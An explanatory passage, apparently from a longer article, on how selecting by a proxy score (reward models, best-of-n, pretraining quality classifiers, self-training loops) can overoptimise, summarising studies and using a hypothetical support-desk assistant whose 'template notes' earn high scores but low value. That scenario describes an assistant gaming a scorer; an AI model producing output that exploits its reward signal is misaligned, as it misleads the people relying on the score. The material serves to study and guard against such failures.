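They also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring, but both models are small and old, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 texts would also probably miss a one-in-100,000 exploit that very strong selection would find.

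Kwa and colleagues discuss squashing the scores into a bounded range as one remedy. This can help when a model trains directly on the size of the score, but not when a cut-off selects the notes, because squashing doesn't change which notes score highest.

### KL divergence as a measure of selection strength

Comparing a cut-off with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning requires a common unit of selection strength. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the selected items and the original ones:

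$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is how common item $x$ is in the original pool, and $P(x)$ is how common it is after selection. KL is the average, over the selected items, of the natural logarithm of $P(x)/Q(x)$, which is how many times more common the item has become. It is measured in *nats*, and a KL of zero means that selection has not changed how common any item is.

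Keeping the top fraction $k$ makes every kept item $1/k$ times as common, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/k)$. This gives 2.30 nats for a 10% cut-off and 4.61 for a 1% cut-off.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the standard formula for selection strength in nats is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of this method, describes it as roughly taking the top $1/n$ of the distribution. Best-of-$n$ is slightly weaker than that. Best-of-10 comes to 1.40 nats, while taking the top 10% comes to 2.30, because the best of ten random notes lands in the top 10% of the pool only 65% of the time. Strength grows slowly with $n$, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI had typically been able to reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

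Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, and the scorer prefers yes. Selection can at most double the frequency of yes, so the KL never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples, which is a safe assumption for case notes several sentences long but not for multiple-choice answers.

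KL measures how far selection has moved the items, not whether they have improved. The 2% cut-off has a KL of 3.91 nats whether or not the pool contains template notes, but the mean value is 0.44 with them and 1.71 without.

A small KL does not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while its KL stays as close to zero as one likes. Suppose one note in 1,000 had a score of 1,000 and the assistant began to write ten times as many of them. The mean score would rise by about 9, but the KL would be only 0.014 nats. Kwa and colleagues conclude that limits on KL cannot by themselves explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

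Methods that look gentler than a cut-off can also do worse. For a given KL, weighting each item by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ gives the highest possible mean score, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger selection. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL would produce the same weighting if it worked perfectly. Khalaf and colleagues recommend *soft best-of-n* as a hedge against a misleading scorer. It uses these weights to pick one of the $n$ candidates at random, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, hedged methods beat ordinary best-of-n.

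But weighting the support desk's whole pool in this way gives a mean value of 0.41 at the best setting, $\lambda \approx 0.7$, compared with 1.06 for the best cut-off. A cut-off treats a score of 5 the same as a score of 3, while the weighting counts a note with a score of 5 four times as much as one with a score of 3 and gives the template notes 17% of the total weight.

### The scaling laws of 2022

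The calculations so far assume a particular set of errors. The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues show how the curve turns for real reward models. They used a large model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. The labels marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers.

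Let $d$ be the square root of the KL from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods and for different reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly selection pays off at the start and $\beta$ is how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Since KL is the square of $d$, the whole gain has gone by the time the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the fall after it is more gradual.

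Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. It still fitted when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to results they had already seen.

The trend appears only in averages over many questions. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge". Among 100 it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score than the sponge. Among 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model rated above the sponge, so the gold scores were imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want.

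With 90,000 training comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons improved it considerably. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

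A KL limit found by testing best-of-n is a poor guide to when reinforcement learning should stop, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same improvement and also took more KL to overoptimise. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can affect behaviour a lot. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

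Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning, hoping to keep the model where the scorer is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. It only made training settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. They warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds, the strength of the penalty is another form of the cut-off, and developers have to choose it by checking a gold measure.

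Their results also seem to conflict with those of Kwa and colleagues, who proved that light-tailed, independent errors cannot cause overoptimisation and found light tails in the reward models they tested. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the features that earn a text an undeserved score also make it worse. The template notes fit this explanation.

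### How the amount of training data sets the limit

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the curve changes with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a preprint revised in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a KL limit of $K$, the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

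$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

The derivation assumes that selection means choosing among many responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model that stays within $K$ nats of the original can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, even with perfect information. The training data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others. The best of $m$ independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ on average, so the gain cannot grow faster than the square root of $\ln M$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a scorer that come within a constant factor of both limits.

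To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. In the noisy condition, a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

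These results are good evidence that returns to more data diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Under the bare square-root formula, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

The main new advice for designers is to let the KL limit grow in proportion to $\ln M$. Ten times as many comparisons would support an extra 2.3 nats, which for a cut-off means keeping a share one-tenth as large. The formula doesn't give a starting point, so designers still have to find one workable cut-off by testing.

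The advice also assumes that the training labels come from the gold measure, as they did in the experiments. The support desk uses thumbs-up ratings instead, so collecting ten times as many would not make a 1% cut-off any safer.

In Aouad and colleagues' construction, selecting beyond the limit brings no more benefit but does no harm, because the scorer makes the best possible use of its data. Their theorem therefore doesn't establish their warning that further selection risks overoptimisation. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, such as scoring errors that are correlated with low value. The preprint also has no human judges, and it only approximates reinforcement learning, by reweighting a fixed set of responses.

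### Finding a cut-off by testing

The support desk can't find its own peak from any of these formulas, because the peak depends on how many template notes are in the pool and how bad they are. The company has to measure value at several cut-offs. A note in the top 1% is also in the top 10%, so testing by score band takes less of the engineers' time than testing a separate sample for each cut-off.

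1. Rank the month's notes by score and mark off five bands: the top 1%, then 1–2%, 2–5%, 5–10% and 10–20%.
2. Pick 40 notes at random from each band and give them to engineers without their scores.
3. Average the results within each band, and combine the bands in proportion to their size to get the mean value at each cut-off.
4. Plot mean value and mean score against the share kept, with error bars on the values.
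5. Choose the loosest cut-off whose mean value is within one standard error of the best.
6. Test a fresh sample of the notes that this cut-off keeps.

The last step is necessary because the winner's curse applies to cut-offs as well as notes. The cut-off that looks best in step 4 probably looks a little better than it is because of chance.

With 40 tests per band, the support desk needs 200 hours of engineers' time. The true average values of the five bands, from the highest scores down, are −0.93, 1.81, 1.40, 1.07 and 0.77. If we assume for simplicity that each test measures value exactly, the company would see at once that something is badly wrong with its top-scoring notes, and it would find the problem by reading a few of them.

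The mean value at each cut-off has a standard error of about 0.07. That is easily small enough to detect the fall from 1.02 at the 5% cut-off to 0.44 at 2%, but far too large to distinguish 5% from 10%, where the values differ by only 0.03. Distinguishing those two reliably would take more tests than there are notes. The company doesn't need to, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and a slightly wrong choice there loses almost no value. Under the rule in step 5, the company would most likely stay with its present 10% cut-off.

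The rule is to use the looser cut-off because erring on the strict side loses more value. Mean value is 0.15 below its peak when 20% of the notes are kept, and 0.62 below when 2% are kept. A looser cut-off also loses less value if the pool gets worse. If template notes doubled to 2% of the pool, mean value would drop from 1.02 to 0.56 at the 5% cut-off, but only from 1.05 to 0.85 at the 10% cut-off.

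For methods that sample several answers at run time, Khalaf and colleagues offer HedgeTune, an algorithm that automates the search for how strongly to select. It uses a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards to calculate the setting that maximizes the expected true reward. Designers calibrate once and then use that setting on new requests. The setting is reliable only to the extent that the calibration set resembles later data.

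Sometimes there are too few gold tests to locate the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule for reinforcement learning that requires only an upper limit on how different the proxy and the true reward can be. They represent both rewards as directions and set the limit as an angle, $\theta$, between them. Early in training, a small change in behaviour increases the proxy reward a lot, and any true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy must then be increasing too. Later changes of the same size increase the proxy reward less. The rule stops training once the increase per unit of change falls below a threshold proportional to $\sin\theta$, because some true reward within the limit would then start to decrease.

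In their small simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it stops as soon as any permitted reward might fall, and this caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designers set $\theta$ too low, the protection can fail completely. Estimating $\theta$ well may itself require expert judgements, so the rule is better suited to cases where overoptimisation would do serious harm than to a support desk that can test 200 notes.

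A cut-off found in any of these ways applies only to the pool the company tested it on. Once the assistant trains on the kept notes, it will write a different pool, so the company should repeat the sweep before trusting the same cut-off again.

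## Filtering training text by a quality score

Developers of language models face the support desk's problem on a much larger scale when they choose web pages for pretraining. They select from trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and they can't try out a web page the way an engineer tries out a case note. The usual gold measure is to train a model on the kept pages and test it, so each point on the curve of value against cut-off requires another training run.

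### How a classifier scores web pages

The most common scorer is a classifier that learns to tell trusted text from raw web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard recipe:

1. Choose a small trusted set, such as Wikipedia articles, books or good answers to questions.
2. Take equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and from the raw web text.
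3. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two sets a document came from.
5. Score each raw document by its predicted probability of being a trusted one, and keep the top fraction.

The classifier is trained without quality labels. It learns only whether a document came from the trusted set or the raw web pages, so any difference between the two sets can affect the score. When Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, as the trusted set, the classifier learned to prefer short documents because OpenOrca's were shorter than the web pages. Changing which OpenOrca documents they used didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when they chose raw web pages of matching length.

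Step 5 uses a hard threshold. GPT-3's developers used a randomised one, which Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, copied. For each document with score $s$, the filter draws a random number $\tau$ from a Pareto distribution and keeps the document if $\tau > 1 - s$. If the distribution starts at zero, as it must for this rule to discard anything, the chance of keeping a document is

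$$\Pr(\text{keep} \mid s) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. A document with a perfect score always passes. One with a score of 0.5 passes 67% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ but only 4% of the time at $\alpha = 8$. Even a document with a score of zero has a 0.4% chance at $\alpha = 8$, so some text that the classifier dislikes always gets through.

The share of text that developers keep varies a lot. Gao reports that GPT-3's filter kept about 1.3% of its data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open model, describes trials of two classifiers for a later stage of training. The first kept 65.6% of the web text with a cut-off of only 0.033. The second, a classifier for educational text, kept 20.3% with a cut-off of 2 and 5.8% with a cut-off of 3. These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's, because OLMo 2's developers started from text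 they had already selected for pretraining.

### Strict filtering with the amount of text held constant

Leo Gao, who later led the 2022 experiments on reward models, ran the first direct test of whether stricter filtering of this kind is always better. He used a classifier trained to distinguish pages that Reddit users had linked to (the OpenWebText2 dataset) from unfiltered pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. He built training sets at six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on them.

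Every training set contained 40 GB of text, so a shortage of training text cannot explain why one model did worse than another. A stricter filter needed more of the archive to reach 40 GB. If the kept documents were of average length, the strictest setting needed about 580 GB and the mildest about 70 GB.

Gao tested the models on 13 tasks. Several results were close to chance or too noisy to show a trend. On most of the remaining tasks, performance rose and then fell as the filter got stricter, and on almost all tasks the strictest filter did not produce the best model. The best setting varied by task. Gao's error bars reflect the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs on the same data, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact peaks.

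He then checked what kinds of text the filter was removing. He used a second classifier, trained to tell books from OpenWebText, to measure how book-like each training set was. The book-like share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. It should have risen as junk disappeared if the filter were selecting good text of every kind. Text resembling the abstracts of medical papers started to disappear earlier than book-like text. Performance on the two tasks closest to these kinds of text also fell, but only at somewhat stricter settings.

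Gao speculated that the cause was Goodhart's law, specifically the regressional kind. The regressional explanation is doubtful, because independent, normally distributed noise does not make value fall as selection gets stricter. A classifier that gives novels and medical abstracts low scores for not looking like OpenWebText2 makes systematic errors, and a stricter cut-off gives those errors more influence over which text remains.

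Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found a similar pattern with a different classifier, which Google had used for PaLM. They filtered C4, an already cleaned web collection, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with no further filtering, average performance on question-answering tasks improved by 2.5% when they kept 91% of the text, but by only 0.7% when they kept 46%. Here too, the stricter filter left less text to train on, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

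Removing the lowest-scoring 27% of the text improved performance by 1.2%, while removing the highest-scoring 27% reduced it by 3.1%, so the scores contained useful information. But filtering out low-scoring text worsened performance on questions about books at every setting, by 6.7% at the strictest, even though the classifier had learned to give higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia and books.

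### Why the kept text does not resemble the trusted set

Findings by Nait Saada and colleagues make this result about books less strange. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using five trusted sets and a range of cut-offs, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. They always kept enough text to train each model without repeating any. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved as the filter got stricter, but it dipped at the strictest setting when the trusted set consisted of mathematical web pages.

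They also measured each model's loss on the trusted set, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If filtering helped by collecting text similar to the trusted set, this loss should have fallen along with the errors on ARC-Easy. For four of the five trusted sets, it fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

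The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. Let $r$ be how common a kind of document is in the trusted set, divided by how common it is in the raw text. An ideal classifier gives the score

$$s = \frac{r}{1 + r}.$$

Suppose the support desk trained such a classifier on a set of notes that its engineers trust. Notes about passwords make up 30% of both the trusted set and the pool, so $r = 1$ and the score is 0.5. Notes that quote a crash report make up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the pool, so $r = 20$ and the score is 0.95. Because the score depends on how much more common a kind of note is in the trusted set than in the pool, a strict cut-off would keep the notes with crash reports and drop all the notes about passwords, even though the trusted set contains 15 times as many notes about passwords.

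Nait Saada and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing one trusted set into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring band and rose sharply on the lowest. They think this helps on benchmarks because trusted documents that look like ordinary web text are probably worse than the rest. A method that deliberately matched all of OpenOrca produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy.

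They also report that training on filtered text can beat training on the trusted set, with an accuracy of 53.8% compared with 50.1%. Real trusted sets are too small to train on, so this experiment used the top 20% of the web text, as scored by an earlier classifier, as the trusted set. The comparison therefore shows only that a second, stricter round of filtering beat a single loose one.

The benchmark gains also call for some caution, because Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering moved the kept text closer to the benchmark questions. They conclude that this kind of filter is only a way to align training text better with evaluations. This may be why accuracy kept rising in their experiments but not in Gao's, which covered a wider range of tasks. A developer who chooses a filter by its benchmark results risks overoptimising the benchmark, because the supposed gold measure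 is then also used for selection.

### When unfiltered text wins

Another question is whether to discard any text from a fixed collection. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a preprint from May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tried to find the best result that each version of a collection could give with unlimited computing power. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it.

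| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too much duplicated text | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% |

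For each version, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time, with many passes over the same text. They measured loss on two other collections of filtered web text and one of synthetic text, so the test did not favour raw web pages. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool did worse than those trained on text from the first four filters and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained on text from any of the five filters, after enough training.

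The DCLM-Baseline filter left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million. Training on the unfiltered pool still worked better. This shows that a developer with a fixed pool and plenty of computing power may lose more by discarding text than by training on junk. It doesn't show that unfiltered text is better token for token, because the unfiltered pool was nearly seven times as large.

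Large models can also tolerate a lot of junk text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original pool. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters performed better with every amount of shuffled text except the largest than with the original pool alone. Shuffled pages still contain information about which words occur together, and a large enough model can learn from this without getting worse at handling normal sentences.

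They expect confident falsehoods to be more harmful than gibberish, because a model cannot tell them from good text. In a small check of web pages on four academic subjects, far more pages supported the right answer to a test question than contradicted it. The support desk's template notes resemble confident falsehoods more than gibberish, so the success of unfiltered web text is no reason for the company to stop filtering them.

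Mohri and colleagues also estimated how much compute training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would need before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. With a larger pool, this takes longer. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the pool of 670 million tokens to beat RefinedWeb, but about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. Larger models beat it sooner. The researchers extrapolated these trends in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both estimates were near $10^{30}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations in training), about 2,000 times the roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ they estimated for the largest current pretraining runs.

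The agreement between the two estimates is only limited evidence that they are right. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole crawl about 40 times. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates also extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times as large as the biggest one tested. The comparison is only with RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, so the estimate doesn't show when a developer should stop using one.

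### Separating the possible causes

When strict filtering gives disappointing results, the score may be flawed, the filter may have removed whole kinds of text, too little data may remain, or the model may have enough computing power to make use of worse text.

A shortage of text is the easiest cause to isolate. It does not explain Gao's result, because the models got worse even though every setting had 40 GB of text. Shortage can still be a serious problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that relaxing a quality filter consistently beat repeating a small, top-scoring slice of text. At equal repetition, however, higher-scoring text gave lower loss. In that case the score was a good guide, and the strict cut-off did harm because it left too little text.

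Selecting on a flawed score can do damage by removing whole kinds of text, so such a loss is compatible with Goodhart's law. Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of losing a kind of text by removing each of nine sources in turn from a mixed collection, and average performance fell in seven cases. A source's content mattered more than its size. Dropping books, 7% of the text, lowered performance by 2.7%, while dropping academic papers, 13% of the text, did not lower it.

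Keeping the sources in balance doesn't completely solve the problem. In *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), every selection method preserved the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources, but models trained on only the top-scoring text still predicted ordinary text much worse than models trained on a random selection. This is probably because choosing only top-scoring text also removes variety within each source, especially within web pages, which made up most of the collection.

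Differences in computing power explain the results of Mohri and colleagues but not Gao's, because Gao's models were all the same size and trained for the same number of steps. A larger model is harmed less by training on a bad page, but it still can't learn from a good page that the filter wrongly discarded.

### Choosing a filter

Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to use a filter to remove bad text at scale, not to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. Longpre and colleagues' best average result, with 91% of the text kept, supports this. Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models on separate bands of web text, and those trained on middling bands predicted the top 5% of the text better than a model trained on that top 5%. Their ARC-Easy results favor a stricter filter, though, so one may suit a developer who needs a model for one narrow purpose.

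A second option is to sample text with a probability that rises with its score, instead of keeping only the highest-scoring text. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four criteria, such as educational value, and trained a model to predict a rating for each criterion. They then sampled 30 billion tokens out of 260 billion, using the same exponential weights as in the support desk's calculation, with $\lambda = 1/\tau$ and ratings in standard deviations. A higher *temperature* $\tau$ makes the selection depend less on the ratings. At $\tau = 2$, a document two standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be picked next as an average one.

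They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection and averaged its scores on ten tasks. Random selection gave 44.9.

| Criterion | Top-scoring text only | Sampling at $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

Sampling didn't change the average for the best criterion, but it spread the gains more evenly over the tasks. It helped most where taking the top-scoring text was worse than choosing at random, so it is a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't yet know how good a score is. Sampling still favours exploits with very high scores, so it doesn't defend against them, and at the support desk this kind of weighting did worse than a cut-off. Wettig and colleagues found one possible exploit in highly rated pages that were *about* schools and universities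 but didn't teach anything.

Some developers repeat the highest-scoring text and keep much of the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this beat a single cut-off in trials with 1-billion-parameter models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same approach with twenty quality tiers, each with its own repeat rate, and notes that the classifier must then rank documents reliably over the full range of scores. With a single cut-off, the classifier only needs to be accurate for documents that score near it.

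Quotas prevent filtering by score from eliminating a whole category. Suppose 2,000 of the support desk's 10,000 notes are about hardware. They are as useful as the rest, but they score one standard deviation lower on average because most of the notes used to train the scorer were about software. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and we ignore the template notes, hardware's share of the kept notes falls from 20% to 8% when the company keeps half of the notes, to 3% when it keeps a tenth, and to 1% when it keeps a hundredth. Keeping the top tenth of each group would give 200 hardware notes instead of 30.

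The quota is right in this example only because the hardware notes are as useful as the others. If they were worse, the quota would force the company to keep 170 poor notes in place of better ones. Engineers could check whether they are worse by testing a few dozen notes from each group. A quota also works only for categories that somebody has defined, and it does nothing about template notes within each group.

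Developers need to retest any filter when model size changes. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered pool went from the worst choice to the best as computing power increased, so a developer who tested only the smallest model would have picked the wrong data for the largest. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in the best cut-off across model sizes once they allowed for noise, so developers can't rely on a simple formula to adjust it. Beam's developers tuned their repeat rates on a series of models of increasing size. With such a series, a developer can at least see whether a filter's advantage is shrinking before starting the full training run.

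## Retraining repeatedly on what the score kept

When a system writes its own training data, the score cut-off used in one round also affects the pool of text for the next, so a cut-off that works one month can fail two months later. This effect is weaker for web page filters, which mostly act on text that other people wrote.

### The self-training recipe

Self-training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes answers to a set of questions.
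2. A scorer or some other check rates them.
3. The developers keep the answers that pass.
4. They fine-tune on those answers and return to step 1 with the new model.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this method for language models in *STaR*. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model questions with known answers and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned on it, restarting from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, accuracy reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

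The basic loop eventually stalled because the model learned only from questions it could already answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the right answer to each question it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had been written without seeing the answer.

This filter removes every wrong answer, but a right answer is only a proxy for good reasoning. A model that guesses at random among five options is right a fifth of the time, and the reasoning attached to each lucky guess goes into the training data. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR often harms calibration, so the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to how often it is right.

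### What repeated selection does to a model's output

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out where such a loop ends up when people select the outputs they prefer. One of their examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset.

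In their model, the selector sees $K$ items from the current model and picks item $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward, which corresponds to the proxy score. The next model trains only on the picks. If $p_t(x)$ is how common $x$ is in round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,u(x)}{u(x) + u(x_2) + \dots + u(x_K)}\right],$$

where $u(x)$ is short for $e^{r(x)}$ and $x_2, \dots, x_K$ are the other items on offer. The expectation is how many times more common $x$ becomes, and it can't exceed $K$. When $K$ is very large, each round simply multiplies the frequency of every item by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

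After $t$ rounds, the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$. This is the exponential weighting from the support desk's earlier calculation, with $\lambda = t$, so selection gets stronger each round even if nobody changes a setting. Ferbach and colleagues note that reinforcement learning would give the same result with a KL penalty that weakens in proportion to $1/t$. At the support desk, one round would raise the share of template notes from 1% to 36%, and the mean value of all notes would be 0.29. After two rounds, the share would be 80% and the mean value −0.41.

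The proofs assume that each new model reproduces the picks exactly, which would take unlimited data and capacity. They also assume that the reward has a maximum, $r_*$, and that the first model sometimes produces items as close to it as one likes. The average of $e^{r}$ then rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain is larger when the items differ more in reward, and it is zero only when they all have the same reward. If the first model has some chance of producing items with the maximum reward, the loop ends with a model that produces only those items, in the same relative proportions as at the start. The loop can't produce anything that the first model couldn't. Since $r$ is the reward used for selection, the theorem guarantees a higher proxy score but not a better result on the target.

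Small experiments matched the theory. When points came from eight Gaussian clusters and the reward favoured those near the centre of one cluster, only that cluster remained after five rounds of retraining. In "two moons", a standard test set of two interlocking crescents, rewarding one crescent eliminated the other. Ferbach and colleagues then used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using an image classifier to compute the reward. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the model eventually generated almost nothing but planes.

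When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, the class proportions became steadily more unequal. This reward doesn't name any class, but the classifier was surer about some classes than others. Precision, a measure of how realistic the individual images are, rose at the same time, so somebody checking the images one at a time would probably have concluded that the loop was working.

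Adding real data in every round prevented these collapses. When half of the training data was real, all eight clusters and both crescents remained, with more points in the rewarded region. When two thirds was real, the CIFAR-10 classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

### How template notes multiply

In the support desk's first month, template notes are 1% of the pool and 10% of the kept set. Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant on the kept set, and the assistant then writes template notes as often as it saw them in training. The next pool contains 1,000 template notes, as many as the company keeps. Only about two ordinary notes score higher than these, so after one retraining round the kept set is almost entirely template notes.

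The usual precaution is to mix *anchor data*, trusted data from outside the loop, into every retraining round. Suppose half of the training mix is old notes that engineers have tested, none of them template notes. The ordinary notes keep the same distribution of scores and values as before.

| Month | Template notes in the pool | Template notes in the kept set | Mean score of the kept set | Mean value of the kept set |
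|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 2.79 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 3.94 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The anchor data delays the takeover by only a month. In month 2, the kept notes are still better than the pool, which has a mean value of −0.05. A company that only checked whether its scorer did better than random selection would find nothing wrong until month 3.

The general condition is short. Let $e$ be the share of exploits in the pool, $k$ the fraction of the pool that the company keeps, and $w$ the weight of kept data in the training mix. If every exploit passes the filter, exploits make up $e/k$ of the kept set until they fill it. The anchor data contains none, so the next pool has an exploit share of

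$$e_{\text{next}} = \frac{w}{k}\,e.$$

The share of template notes shrinks only if $w < k$, where $w$ is the weight on kept data and $k$ is the fraction kept. With a 10% cut-off, this means anchor data has to make up more than 90% of the training mix. If kept notes are 5% of the mix, the share of template notes halves every month. If they are 20%, it doubles every month until template notes fill the kept set in the fifth month.

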